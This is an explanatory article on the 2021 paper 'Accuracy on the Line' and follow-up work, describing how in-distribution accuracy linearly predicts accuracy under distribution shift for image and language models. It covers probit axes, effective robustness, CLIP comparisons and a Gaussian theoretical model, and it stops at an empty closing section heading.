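# "Accuracy on the Line" (Miller et al., 2021): how accuracy on familiar data predicts accuracy on shifted data

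## What did the paper ask, and how did it measure the answer?

*Accuracy on the Line* (John Miller, Rohan Taori and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2021) asks how a model's score on familiar kinds of data relates to its score on unfamiliar ones. The researchers trained thousands of models, mostly image classifiers. They tested each model on data like its training data and again on data that differed in some way, such as photographs from other cameras or satellite images from later years. For many pairs of datasets, the two scores fell close to a straight line once the researchers rescaled the axes. "Accuracy on the line" has since become a name for this pattern. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) describes it as a useful heuristic for choosing between models, though one that fails on some benchmarks.

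Developers usually pick the model with the best score on a held-out test set, then use it in a setting that differs from the one where they collected the data. "Accuracy on the Line" asks whether a model that scores higher than another on the usual test will also be more accurate in the new setting.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) describes a thought experiment in which a developer trains a network to tell cows from camels in a collection of labelled photographs. The developer uses empirical risk minimisation (ERM), ordinary training that minimises average error on the training set, with no special step for robustness. Most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts, so the network can do well by labelling green scenes "cow" and beige scenes "camel". The link between grass and cows is a spurious correlation, a pattern that helps prediction on the training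 data but fails or misleads elsewhere. Accuracy on held-out photographs from the same collection is in-distribution (ID) accuracy. Accuracy on a different collection, such as photographs of cows on beaches, is out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, and the difference between the two collections is a distribution shift. Real recognition algorithms have failed under such a shift. The ones in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) found cows in alpine pastures but missed or misclassified them on beaches.

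In the cow and camel example, a network with higher ID accuracy than another could have either higher or lower OOD accuracy. It might recognize the animal's shape better, which should also help on the beach. Or it might rely more on the grass, which would raise its ID accuracy but lower its OOD accuracy. If models differ in how much they rely on each cue, a plot of OOD accuracy against ID accuracy should show widely scattered points.

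### What theory could guarantee

The mathematical theory of the problem, known as domain adaptation, did not rule out a cloud. Write D for the training distribution, D' for the shifted one and acc(f) for the accuracy of a model f. The classical guarantees have roughly the form

|acc_D(f) − acc_D'(f)| ≤ d(D, D')

where d is some distance between the distributions. If d is 0.3, a model with 90% ID accuracy may have any OOD accuracy from 60% to 100%, and a model with 80% may have anything from 50% to 100%. The second model can therefore be the better one on D'. Only when d is small does the inequality pin OOD accuracy down, and then it pins it to the ID accuracy itself.

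In practice d is often large. A common choice for d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to any single event. If 2% of the training photographs have a sandy background and 95% of the new ones do, the distance is at least 0.93, and the bound rules out almost nothing, even for a classifier that ignores backgrounds. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009) proved a bound of this type in *Domain Adaptation* and remarked that it is generally uninformative, because the distance can be large even where adaptation is easy.

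Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, had a better distance. They counted only those events on which two classifiers from the chosen class disagree, which makes the distance smaller and lets a researcher estimate it from unlabelled data. Leaving out a term for sampling error, their result is

error on D' ≤ error on D + ½ · distance + λ

where λ is the combined error, on both distributions, of the single classifier that does best on the two together. This is still a ceiling. It gives no indication of where below the ceiling a particular model will land, or whether models will keep their order.

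In experiments reported in 2020, D'Amour and colleagues also found that models with the same ID accuracy can differ widely in OOD accuracy, a situation they called underspecification.

### Lines in the rebuilt test sets

Another group of experiments had found a much more regular pattern. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two standard image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 (tiny pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes). They went back to the original image sources, repeated the original labelling procedures as closely as they could, and ran existing models on the new test sets. They were looking for adaptive overfitting, meaning that published scores may have risen above the models' real ability because researchers had spent a decade tuning models against the same test images.

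Accuracy did drop, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the order of the models barely changed, and simple formulas described the new scores:

- CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7%
- ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2%

The slopes are above 1, so recent models gained more on the new images than on the old ones. On CIFAR-10, the best model's accuracy fell only from 98.4% to 95.5%, while the accuracy of an older method based on random features fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. Adaptive overfitting should produce the opposite pattern, with the most heavily tuned recent models gaining less on the new images. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder, a small and unintended distribution shift.

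A side experiment showed that even a small shift can matter. The team made three versions of the new ImageNet test set from one pool of correctly labelled images, varying only how readily crowd workers had matched an image to its class. Compared with the original test, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the first version, 3.2 points lower on the second and 2.1 points higher on the third. In all three versions, the models still lay close to a line.

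Results on text were similar. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) wrote four new test sets for SQuAD and ran more than 100 submitted models on them. SQuAD is a benchmark in which a model answers a question by marking a span of text in a passage. The score is F1, which measures the word overlap between the model's answer and a human one. R² is the share of variation in the new scores that the fitted line accounts for, and an R² of 1 is a perfect fit.

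| Source of the new passages | Average gap to the original test (F1 points) | Slope of the line | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia (as in SQuAD) | 1.5 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| New York Times | 3.8 | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 1.19 | 0.90 |
| Amazon reviews | 17.4 | 1.36 | 0.89 |

The paper's authors answered about 1,000 questions on each set as a human baseline. Their scores fell by only 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0 points on the last three sets, so the questions had not simply become harder for everyone.

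The bounds don't explain these results. The theory can make OOD accuracy predictable only by making it nearly equal to ID accuracy, which would put the models close to the diagonal on a plot. On CIFAR-10, ImageNet, Reddit and Amazon, the models were well below the diagonal, but their OOD accuracy was still predictable. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave et al., 2020) then found linear trends for several more ImageNet shifts, including photographs of objects in unusual scenes and frames from videos. Still, most of the evidence came from reproductions of existing benchmarks, and most of the image models were convolutional neural networks, the dominant design of the 2010s. The linear trend may have been specific to those benchmarks or networks, so Miller et al. (2021) tested how widely it held.

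### The procedure

For each pair of distributions the core experiment had three steps:

1. Train many models on samples from D, independently of one another, varying the architecture, the amount of training data, the random seed, the optimisation algorithm and other settings.
2. Test every model on held-out data from D and on data from D'.
3. Plot one point per model, with ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and OOD accuracy on the vertical, and fit a straight line.

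Each point is a single trained model, not an average over random seeds, so random variation in training adds scatter. Most points have a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval, the range of true accuracies compatible with the number of correct answers on a test set of that size. For example, a model that scored 93.0% on the 2,000 images of the first rebuilt CIFAR-10 test has an interval from 91.8% to 94.1%, so deviations from the line within that range may be due to chance. For a few datasets, "Accuracy on the Line" replaces plain accuracy with a stricter measure. On wildlife photographs, for example, it averages F1 scores over species, so that rare species count as much as common ones.

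The axes need more explanation. Accuracy cannot leave the range from 0 to 1, so a straight line with a slope other than 1 soon runs into trouble. Extend the CIFAR-10 formula above downwards and it predicts an accuracy of zero for a model that scored 43% on the original test, although blind guessing among ten classes gets 10%. Miller and colleagues therefore put both accuracies through the probit transform, written Φ⁻¹. Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ runs the calculation backwards, from a probability to a z. It maps accuracies between 0 and 1 onto the whole number line:

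| Accuracy | 50% | 55% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probit value | 0 | 0.13 | 1.28 | 1.64 |

Going from 50% to 55% is a step of 0.13, and going from 90% to 95% is a step of 0.36, nearly three times as long. That matches a common intuition about progress: the first improvement removes a tenth of a model's errors and the second removes half. The linear trend in the paper is a line on these stretched axes,

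Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) ≈ slope × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + offset.

The probit transform raised R² from 0.98 to about 1.0 on two of the rebuilt test sets, ImageNetV2 (the new ImageNet test) and CIFAR-10.2 (a second remake of CIFAR-10). The trend was already strong on ordinary axes, so the transform did not create it. The transform helps mostly at the extremes. A pre-deep-learning classifier in the 2019 ImageNet study scored 35.1% on the original images and 24.1% on the new ones, where the ordinary-scale formula predicts 18.8%. On probit axes, a line through that classifier and the study's best model passes within a percentage point of AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the deep-learning boom, and of several later networks. Recht and colleagues had already reported that the probit scale fitted their data better, so the 2021 team did not choose it just to make their new results look better.

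A high R² depends partly on how spread out the models are. When ID accuracies run from 20% to 98%, a line can account for nearly all the variation in accuracy on D' even if two models with similar ID accuracy differ by a point or two on D'. Such a line is good enough for ranking weak models against strong ones, but less helpful for choosing between two models with nearly equal accuracy.

The researchers deliberately tested very different kinds of models. Some worked directly on pixels: nearest neighbours (which labels an image by copying the labels of the most similar training images), random forests (which take a vote among many decision trees), logistic regression and support vector machines. The testbed also included convolutional networks, from AlexNet to the EfficientNets of 2019, and some models pretrained on other data. If such different models fall on the same line, the cause is very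 unlikely to be a quirk of one architecture.

The main testbed held just over 3,000 fully trained models: 1,895 for CIFAR-10, 592 for satellite images, 461 for tissue slides and 197 for wildlife photographs. A separate collection covered ImageNet, and a small one covered the task of estimating an object's position and orientation. The authors ran about 100,000 evaluations, nearly 40,000 of them on artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 images. These evaluations provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, because they include checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. For example, one CIFAR-10 network saved after each of its 350 passes through the data contributes 350 closely related points. Those points do help test whether a model stays on the line as it learns.

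Researchers still use this method with little change. *Data Curation Matters* (2025) applies it to models of tabular data, again plotting one point per training configuration and measuring the fit with R².

### Height above the line

A reliable line also changes what should count as robustness. In an example from Taori and colleagues, one model falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second has higher OOD accuracy but loses 14 points, while the first loses only 5. Ranking models by OOD accuracy alone therefore confuses general accuracy with robustness to the shift.

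Their remedy was to compare each model with what the line predicts for it. Let β(x) be the OOD accuracy that the line gives for a model with ID accuracy x. The effective robustness of a model f is then

ρ(f) = OOD accuracy of f − β(ID accuracy of f).

By the ImageNet formula above, a model with 80% accuracy on the original test should get 68.6% on the new one. If it gets 72%, its effective robustness is the difference, 3.4 points. The baseline comes from models with ordinary training, so a positive value means that something has raised accuracy on the new test beyond what the model's original accuracy would predict.

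A technique can lift a model above the line while making it less accurate on both tests, so effective robustness alone is not enough. Taori and colleagues found that networks trained to resist adversarial examples (images with tiny changes chosen to cause errors) had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on a test of neighbouring video frames. Yet for a standard network design, the same training lowered accuracy on that test by 8.5 points on average. They therefore proposed also measuring relative robustness, the change in OOD accuracy that a technique causes. A useful technique should score above zero on both measures.

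The same correction can weaken claims about model size. In *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of gradual changes to images, larger models had higher OOD accuracy. With ID accuracy statistically controlled for, the correlation between size and OOD accuracy in one family of models was −0.36. The paper concluded that the larger models' advantage came from better ID accuracy, not from the extra parameters.

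## For which data and which models does the straight line hold?

Miller and colleagues found close fits for very different kinds of shift. The table gives their main results, with R² measured on probit axes.

| Training data → shifted test | What changes | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-10.1 | Rebuilt test set | 0.995 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-10.2 | Rebuilt again, with other annotators | 0.997 | 1,060 |
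| CIFAR-10 → CINIC-10 | Images come from ImageNet | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 → STL-10 | Images come from ImageNet; nine shared classes | 0.995 | 456 |
| CIFAR-10 → fog | Artificial fog over the test images | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet → ImageNetV2 | Rebuilt test set | 0.996 | 219 |
| YCB-Objects | Background textures | 0.975 | 39 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | Later years; worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
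| iWildCam (wildlife), pretrained models | Other camera locations | 0.881 | 66 |
| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | Other camera locations | 0.536 | 63 |

In YCB-Objects, models estimate an object's position and orientation from computer-generated pictures. FMoW models sort satellite images into 62 kinds of land or building use. They learn from images from 2002 to 2013, and the shifted test uses images from 2016 to 2018. Their OOD score is their accuracy in the worst of five world regions, usually Africa. The iWildCam score is macro F1, which gives every species equal weight.

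The line fits much less well for models trained from scratch on iWildCam than in the other cases, leaving nearly half of the variation unexplained. Much of this may be noise, because the score weights all species equally and many of them have ten or fewer photographs in the test data. In the runs without weight decay (a penalty on large weights), the error bars of every model except AlexNet reached the line, but this is weak evidence of a good fit because the error bars are wide.

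Some shifts did not give a straight line. CIFAR-10-C, the collection that includes the fog images, has 19 kinds of corruption. Eight gave clean trends, but others, such as Gaussian noise, did not. The tissue slides and an earlier version of the iWildCam split were also exceptions.

On ImageNet, the team also checked whether a line fitted to standard networks predicted the accuracy of much weaker models, such as nearest neighbours and random forests run on shrunken images. It did so fairly well for ImageNetV2 and a test set of sketches, but less well for ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual poses and settings. So on some shifts, a line that fits good models may not extend to poor ones.

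### What moves a model along the line

The team then changed one part of the training at a time and checked whether the new models still fell on the line it had already fitted. For CIFAR-10 it used ridge regression on raw pixels (low accuracy), a random-features classifier (middling accuracy) and a ResNet, a standard convolutional network (high accuracy).

- **Hyperparameters.** They varied the size of the models, the strength of regularisation and the optimiser settings. ResNet learning rates, for example, ran from 0.00001 to 10.
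- **Training time.** They tested each ResNet after every pass through the data.
- **Amount of data.** They trained on random subsets of 1,000 to 40,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

All three changes moved models along the line without shifting it, with an R² of 0.99 on CIFAR-10.2 in each case. The fit was about as close for CINIC-10 and fog. On FMoW, R² stayed above 0.99 for average accuracy and above 0.91 for worst-region accuracy.

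Where the line holds, a half-trained ResNet and a fully trained simpler model with the same ID accuracy should have about the same OOD accuracy. Collecting more data of the same kind should improve OOD accuracy only as much as the line predicts from the gain in ID accuracy, so it adds no effective robustness.

Pruning, which removes a large share of a network's weights, gave more mixed results. In *Models Out Of Line*, Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues (2022) pruned three network designs by 50% to 95% and fitted a separate line to each design. On CIFAR-10.1, the average R² was 0.85, 0.59 or 0.87, depending on the pruning method. The average was between 0.89 and 0.97 for changes in brightness, but no higher than 0.61 for pixelated images.

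### Models that learned from other data

The models discussed so far were trained only on the task's own training set. Many models in use are first pretrained on other data, which makes "in-distribution" (ID) harder to define. Miller and colleagues used the term only for the task's own data. For a network pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, ID accuracy is still its accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set.

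On CIFAR-10.2 and FMoW, pretraining on other data raised accuracy on both the familiar and the shifted data, and the fine-tuned models stayed on the line of the models trained from scratch. On iWildCam, the fine-tuned models formed a different line. Fine-tuned iWildCam models that used weight decay tended to lie above those that did not, although the best models on both tests used none.

"Accuracy on the Line" suggests, without testing the idea, that training on ImageNet teaches networks to cope with varied viewpoints. That would help with a camera in a new place, but not with satellite images, which are all taken from directly overhead.

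ImageNet models used zero-shot, without any further training on CIFAR-10, departed more clearly from the line. To score them, the team grouped ImageNet's classes into CIFAR-10's, counting any of the more than 100 dog breeds as "dog", for example. These models lay above the CIFAR-10 line but still below the diagonal, where ID and OOD accuracy are equal, even though nothing in their training favoured the original test set over the rebuilt one. Part of the usual drop therefore seems to come from training on CIFAR-10, and part from new images that are harder for current models, though people do about equally well on both sets.

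The team also tested two versions of CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. CLIP can classify an image by comparing it with a written description of each class. Used this way, it lay slightly above the CIFAR-10 line but below the zero-shot ImageNet models. When the researchers trained only CLIP's last layer on the task, it stayed above the line on CIFAR-10 but was close to it on FMoW. They point out that the web has far more pictures of cats and trucks than satellite images of land use.

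Training on extra data does not always move a model above the line. One model was trained on CIFAR-10 plus unlabelled pictures from the much larger collection that CIFAR-10 came from, and it fell exactly on the line. Its developers had selected those pictures with a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, which may have removed the variety that would have helped.

### How much of CLIP's advantage is robustness?

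CLIP's developers reported in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) that zero-shot CLIP models cut the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on shifted data by up to 75%. They argued that a model not trained on ImageNet cannot exploit patterns found only there.

That comparison plots CLIP against ImageNet accuracy, which is ID accuracy for models trained on ImageNet but not for CLIP. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed that models can look more robust when the horizontal axis measures accuracy on a distribution they weren't trained on. They compared ImageNet models with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. With ImageNet accuracy on the horizontal axis, the YFCC models mostly lay above the ImageNet models,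 so they looked more robust. With accuracy on a YFCC test set there instead, the ImageNet models mostly lay above the YFCC models.

Their remedy was to predict OOD accuracy from two ID accuracies, x and y, one for each training set:

logit(OOD accuracy) ≈ a · logit(x) + b · logit(y) + c

The logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), stretches accuracies much as the probit does. The formula describes a plane instead of a line, and a model's effective robustness is its height above that plane. The table shows the average percentage points of effectiveness gained or lost under each method.

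| Models | With one ID test set | With two |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classifiers on CIFAR-like shifts | 2.58 | 0.04 |
| CLIP trained on YFCC, ImageNet shifts | 2.59 | 0.77 |
| CLIP trained on LAION, ImageNet shifts | 5.96 | 0.00 |
| Downloaded CLIP models trained on LAION, ImageNet shifts | 22.59 | 1.30 |

LAION is a large collection of captioned web images. On ImageNet-R, a test set of paintings, cartoons and other renditions, adding the second predictor raised R² from 0.216 to 0.982. An extra predictor always improves the fit to the models used in fitting, but normally by far less than this. The downloaded models were not used in the fitting, and their advantage shrank too, though they kept 7.5 points of it on ImageNet-R.

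The method needs a test set that matches each model's training data, so it can't assess models whose training data is secret. The analysis weakens the idea that CLIP's training method makes it more robust than one would expect from its data. It doesn't change CLIP's accuracy on the shifted tests, so a user who needs to classify sketches still gets better results from CLIP than from an ImageNet model with the same ImageNet accuracy.

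Other work also points to the data. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) had already ruled out the size of the training set as the cause. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues asked whether CLIP does well on sketches and paintings simply because it has seen many of them. They trained a classifier to separate natural images from renditions and applied it to a LAION collection of 200 million images. At least 7.9% of the images (about 16 million) were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% in ImageNet. CLIP models trained only on 57 million natural images did noticeably worse on renditions. A sketch test is therefore partly an ID test for CLIP. The LAION test set used by Shi and colleagues probably contains renditions too, which would help explain why adding it improved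 the predictions so much.

There is some evidence that captions matter in their own right. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of many image classifiers, models trained on images and text took 14 of the top 15 places for OOD accuracy. The best of them reached 0.87, against 0.79 for the best self-supervised model trained on a large dataset. The authors conclude that dataset size cannot be the whole explanation and that the language part probably contributes. However, these OOD accuracies are not corrected for ID accuracy, and two large datasets can contain very different pictures. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) offers a more direct comparison, in which captions were not enough without more varied images. CLIP models trained on captioned ImageNet pictures were not robust to ImageNet's shifts, while those trained on broader collections were.

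### Language models

Research on language models has found a similar pattern, though usually in loss instead of accuracy. Loss measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, examined more than 6,000 checkpoints and found that the loss on one dataset predicts the loss on another through a shifted power law:

L₂ ≈ K · (L₁ − E₁)^κ + E₂

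Here L₁ and L₂ are the two losses, E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses that models trained on that data can reach, and K and κ are fitted constants. The curve moved substantially when the training data changed, but hardly moved with changes to the model's size, context length or optimiser settings. Even swapping Llama, a transformer, for Mamba, which has a very different architecture, made little difference.

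Some of their small models, each trained on about 8 billion tokens, show the size of the effect:

| Model | Training text | Average loss on general text | Average loss on test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | FineWeb-Edu | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| Mamba | C4 | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| Llama | C4 | 3.58 | 4.78 |

The two Mamba models predict general text about equally well, but the one trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, does much better on the tasks. The Llama model trained on C4, a broader web collection, gets similar results to the Mamba model trained on C4. This resembles the image results, where architecture mattered little and different training data could produce a new line. The study is not a direct replication, because it had no matched pairs of ID and OOD test sets and most of the models the team trained were small.

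*Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) compared ID loss with several measures of the geometry of a model's internal representations and found that ID loss was the better predictor of OOD loss.

Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, examined whether language models that do better on one shifted test than their ID accuracy predicts also do so on others. They fine-tuned models of up to 32 billion parameters to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tested them on seven other datasets for the same task. They calculated the difference between each actual score and the score predicted from ID performance, then correlated these differences between pairs of tests. Some correlations were positive and some negative, and the sign for a given pair could change from one model to another. Each correlation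 came from checkpoints of only three training runs, so some of the variation may be chance. Still, the results give little reason to treat effective robustness on one test as a general trait of a model.

### The formal claim

Miller and colleagues also stated the pattern as a definition. A pair of distributions D and D' has the α-approximate correlation property for a set of models if there is a monotone function γ such that every model f in the set satisfies

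|γ(acc_D(f)) − acc_D'(f)| ≤ α.

In other words, ID accuracy alone determines OOD accuracy to within α. Their Conjecture 1 concerns models trained by ERM on D alone. It holds that for shifts such as CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, ImageNet to ImageNetV2 and the FMoW shift, these models have the property with α equal to 1 percentage point and

γ(accuracy) = Φ(slope · Φ⁻¹(accuracy) + offset).

For example, a line with a slope of 1 and an offset of −0.45 roughly fits the best and the random-features results on the first rebuilt CIFAR-10 test. A model with 93.0% ID accuracy should then have an OOD accuracy within a point of 84.8%.

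The experiments support this conjecture but do not prove it. The conjecture limits how far any single model can be from the line, whereas a high R² means only that models are close to it overall. CIFAR-10.1 is also too small for a strict check. It has about 2,000 images, so a score near 85% has a margin of error of about 1.6 points. With 70,000 images, as in CINIC-10's test set, the margin would be about 0.3 points.

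The conjecture cannot extend to every possible model, and a simple construction shows why. Take a classifier f for a task with C classes. For each image, use f's answer with probability p and otherwise pick a class at random. The accuracy of the mixture is

p · acc(f) + (1 − p) / C

on both distributions. As p falls from 1 to 0, the mixture moves in a straight line on ordinary axes, from f's two accuracies down to the point where both equal 1/C. A straight line on ordinary axes generally becomes a curve on probit axes, so the mixtures leave the linear trend. With the slope and offset from the example above:

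| Share of random guesses | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | OOD accuracy on the line | Height above the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.0% | 84.8% | 84.8% | 0 |
| 10% | 84.7% | 77.3% | 71.7% | 5.6 points |
| 50% | 51.5% | 47.4% | 34.0% | 13.4 points |

Guessing half the time gives this classifier an effective robustness of 13 points while ruining it on both tests.

The team therefore thought that a stronger conjecture might hold for all "useful" models trained only on D, but they could not satisfactorily define "useful". Some evidence supported extending the conjecture beyond ERM. Nearest neighbours followed the same trend on several shifts, and earlier studies had found that adversarial training, data augmentation and other robustness methods did no better than ERM on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet or FMoW. A year later, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues could list only a few approaches known to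 put models above the line. Most of them used a larger and more varied pretraining set or altered the training images to resemble the expected shift. The exception was pruning, which had helped on some of the CIFAR-10 corruptions.

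## Why would accuracies fall on a straight line?

Conjecture 1 describes a line but doesn't explain why one would appear. Miller and colleagues looked for a reason in a setting simple enough that they could calculate accuracies exactly. They wanted the simplest data that would still produce a line, and for which the line would disappear under some of the same conditions as it does for real data. They did not intend the setting to describe photographs.

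### Two clouds of points

The task has two equally likely labels, y = 1 and y = −1. Each example x is a list of d numbers that follows a normal distribution:

x | y ~ N(μy, σ²I)

The examples form two round clouds, one around the point μ and the other around −μ. The σ²I means that every coordinate has the same variance σ² and varies independently of the rest. The shift then changes both the centres and the width of the clouds:

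μ' = αμ + βΔ and σ' = γσ

Here α changes the distance between the clouds and γ changes their width. Δ is a vector of length 1 in a random direction, and β controls how far the centres move along it.

The models are linear classifiers. Each has a list of weights θ and uses the sign of the weighted sum θᵀx as its answer, so it is right whenever y · θᵀx is positive. That quantity is normal, with mean θᵀμ and standard deviation ‖θ‖σ, where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ. Therefore

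acc_D(θ) = Φ(θᵀμ / (‖θ‖σ)).

This is where the probit scale comes from in this setting. The probit of the accuracy is the distance from a cloud's centre to the decision boundary, measured in standard deviations. Repeating the calculation for the shifted clouds gives

Φ⁻¹(acc_D'(θ)) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc_D(θ)) + (β/(γσ)) · θᵀΔ/‖θ‖.

The first term is a straight line with slope α/γ. The second is the model's deviation from it, which depends on how far Δ happens to point along θ. Theorem 1 of "Accuracy on the Line" limits this deviation. If θ does not depend on Δ, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

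|Φ⁻¹(acc_D'(θ)) − (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc_D(θ))| ≤ (β/(γσ)) · √(2 log(2/δ)/d).

Any classifier trained only on samples from D meets the condition.

The bound shrinks as d grows because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed in advance. Δ has length 1, so the squares of its d coordinates add up to 1, and a typical coordinate is about 1/√d in size. Since Δ is equally likely to point anywhere, its component along θ has the same distribution as any one coordinate. The proof uses a standard result that this component exceeds z in size with probability at most 2e^(−dz²/2). Setting that expression equal to δ and solving for z gives the square root in the theorem.

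In the paper's simulation, d = 100,000, σ = 10^(−1.5) ≈ 0.032, α = 0.7, β = 0.5 and γ = 1. Take a classifier with 84.1% ID accuracy, which is 1 on the probit scale. The line predicts a probit value of 0.7, or 75.8% OOD accuracy. With δ = 0.05, the error term is about 0.14 probit units, so OOD accuracy should be between roughly 71% and 80%. The typical deviation from the line is about 0.05. With d = 100 and the other values unchanged, the error term would be 4.3 and the bound would be useless.

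The guarantee extends to many classifiers at once, and the error term grows slowly because it depends on their number only through the logarithm. For 100 classifiers, the error term rises from 0.14 to 0.20.

The team trained logistic and ridge regression models on this artificial data, varying the regularisation, the number of training examples and the number of coordinates each model could use. The models' accuracies fell close to the predicted line. So did those of nearest neighbours and random forests, although the theorem doesn't cover them.

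The theorem predicts a line with no offset, so a model with 50% ID accuracy should also have about 50% OOD accuracy. This part of the theorem matches real data less well. The line that roughly fits the first rebuilt CIFAR-10 test has an offset of about −0.45, which this version of the Gaussian model cannot produce.

### Three ways to break the line

The derivation assumes that Δ is independent of θ and that the clouds keep their shape. If either assumption fails, the accuracies may not fall on a line. Miller and colleagues changed these assumptions one at a time.

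First, they let an adversary choose Δ after seeing a classifier. In the simulation, they pointed Δ against one classifier's weights and gave it a length of only 0.03. This lowered the classifier's OOD probit value by 0.47, more than nine times the typical effect of a random Δ of full length. With this shift, a classifier with 84.1% ID accuracy would have about 59% OOD accuracy instead of 76%.

Adversarial examples have a similar effect on real networks. Under one standard attack on CIFAR-10, networks with ordinary training have 0–10% accuracy, however well they do on unaltered images. By 2021, networks trained to resist the attack could reach about 65% under the attack and 91% on unaltered images, so no single line could fit both groups.

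Second, they added training data that contained information about Δ. They trained some logistic regression models with 50 or 100 extra examples from a third distribution, whose centres had moved partly in the same direction as those of D'. These models had higher OOD accuracy but lower ID accuracy than models trained on D alone. Models with the same amount of extra data fell roughly on their own line, which the theorem does not guarantee. This may explain why some pretrained models lie above the usual line.

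The third change is to the shape of the clouds. Suppose the coordinates have different variances, with covariance matrix Σ, and the shift adds the same amount of noise to each, giving a new covariance matrix Σ'. The probit accuracies are then θᵀμ/√(θᵀΣθ) before the shift and θᵀμ/√(θᵀΣ'θ) after it. For all linear classifiers to lie on one line, the ratio of the two square roots must be the same for every θ. That happens only if Σ' is a multiple of Σ, and it isn't, because adding equal noise to unequal variances changes their proportions.

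The paper's simulation gave 490 coordinates a variance of 1/2 and 10 coordinates a variance of 1/200, then added noise with a variance of 1/8 to all of them. To see the effect, imagine two classifiers that each use only one kind of coordinate, with the class means far enough apart for both to reach 97.7% ID accuracy (2 on the probit scale). The noise multiplies each probit value by √(old variance / new variance):

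| Coordinates used | Variance before | Variance after | OOD probit value | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High variance | 0.5 | 0.625 | 1.79 | 96% |
| Low variance | 0.005 | 0.13 | 0.39 | 65% |

The added noise has a quarter of the original variance in the first case, but 25 times the original variance in the second. A classifier that relies on coordinates with very low original variance can therefore do very well on D but badly on D'. Penalising large squared weights discourages this reliance, and the models with the strongest such penalties had the best OOD accuracy in the simulation. Regularisation improved robustness here, whereas in the CIFAR-10.2 experiments it only moved models along the line.

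### Testing the idea on real images

Neighbouring pixels in CIFAR-10 images tend to have similar colours, so the pixels do not vary independently. The covariance argument therefore implies that isotropic Gaussian noise, which has the same variance in every direction, should break the linear relationship between the accuracies, while noise with the same covariance as the images should largely preserve it.

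Miller and colleagues added each kind of noise to the CIFAR-10 test images, at similar strength, and tested the same models on both versions. The linear fit between accuracy on the original and noisy images had an R² of 0.44 with isotropic noise and 0.93 with matched noise. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) repeated the comparison with the same neural networks but measured how often pairs of models gave the same answer. Agreement on the original images also predicted agreement on the noisy images better when the noise was matched.

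This is good evidence that covariance matters, because the prediction could easily have failed. But the evidence comes from one artificial corruption, and the theorem applies only to linear classifiers acting directly on the data, so it doesn't cover deep networks.

Kim, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line*, studied a setting closer to the theorem's conditions. The final layer of a deep network is a linear classifier applied to features computed by the earlier layers, so they examined those features instead of the pixels. They also used test-time adaptation, which adjusts a trained network using unlabelled images from the shifted test. One simple method recalculates the means and variances that some layers use to rescale their inputs.

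Before adaptation, the CIFAR-10 features differed in shape from those of the images with isotropic noise. The average cosine similarity was 0.69 for the class means and 0.75 for the covariances, where 1 means the directions are identical. After adaptation, these values rose to 0.99 and 0.97, and R² rose from below 0.4 to 0.99. The theorem's slope, α/γ, calculated from the sizes of the means and covariances, averaged 0.751 across architectures, compared with a measured slope of 0.758.

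On ImageNet images with another type of noise, the trend was strong after adaptation even though an accuracy gap of about 40 points remained, so adaptation did not produce the line simply by removing the gap. Kim and colleagues do not offer a complete theoretical explanation, because the theorem compares classifiers that share the same features, and each network has its own. The networks also need similar values of α/γ to fall on a common line.

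"Accuracy on the Line" acknowledges that its theory covers only linear classifiers and particular distributions, and that it can't predict which real shifts will give lines. Miller et al. would like a theory that explains why fog produces a clean linear trend on CIFAR-10 while simple Gaussian noise does not.

### Difficult images and similar mistakes

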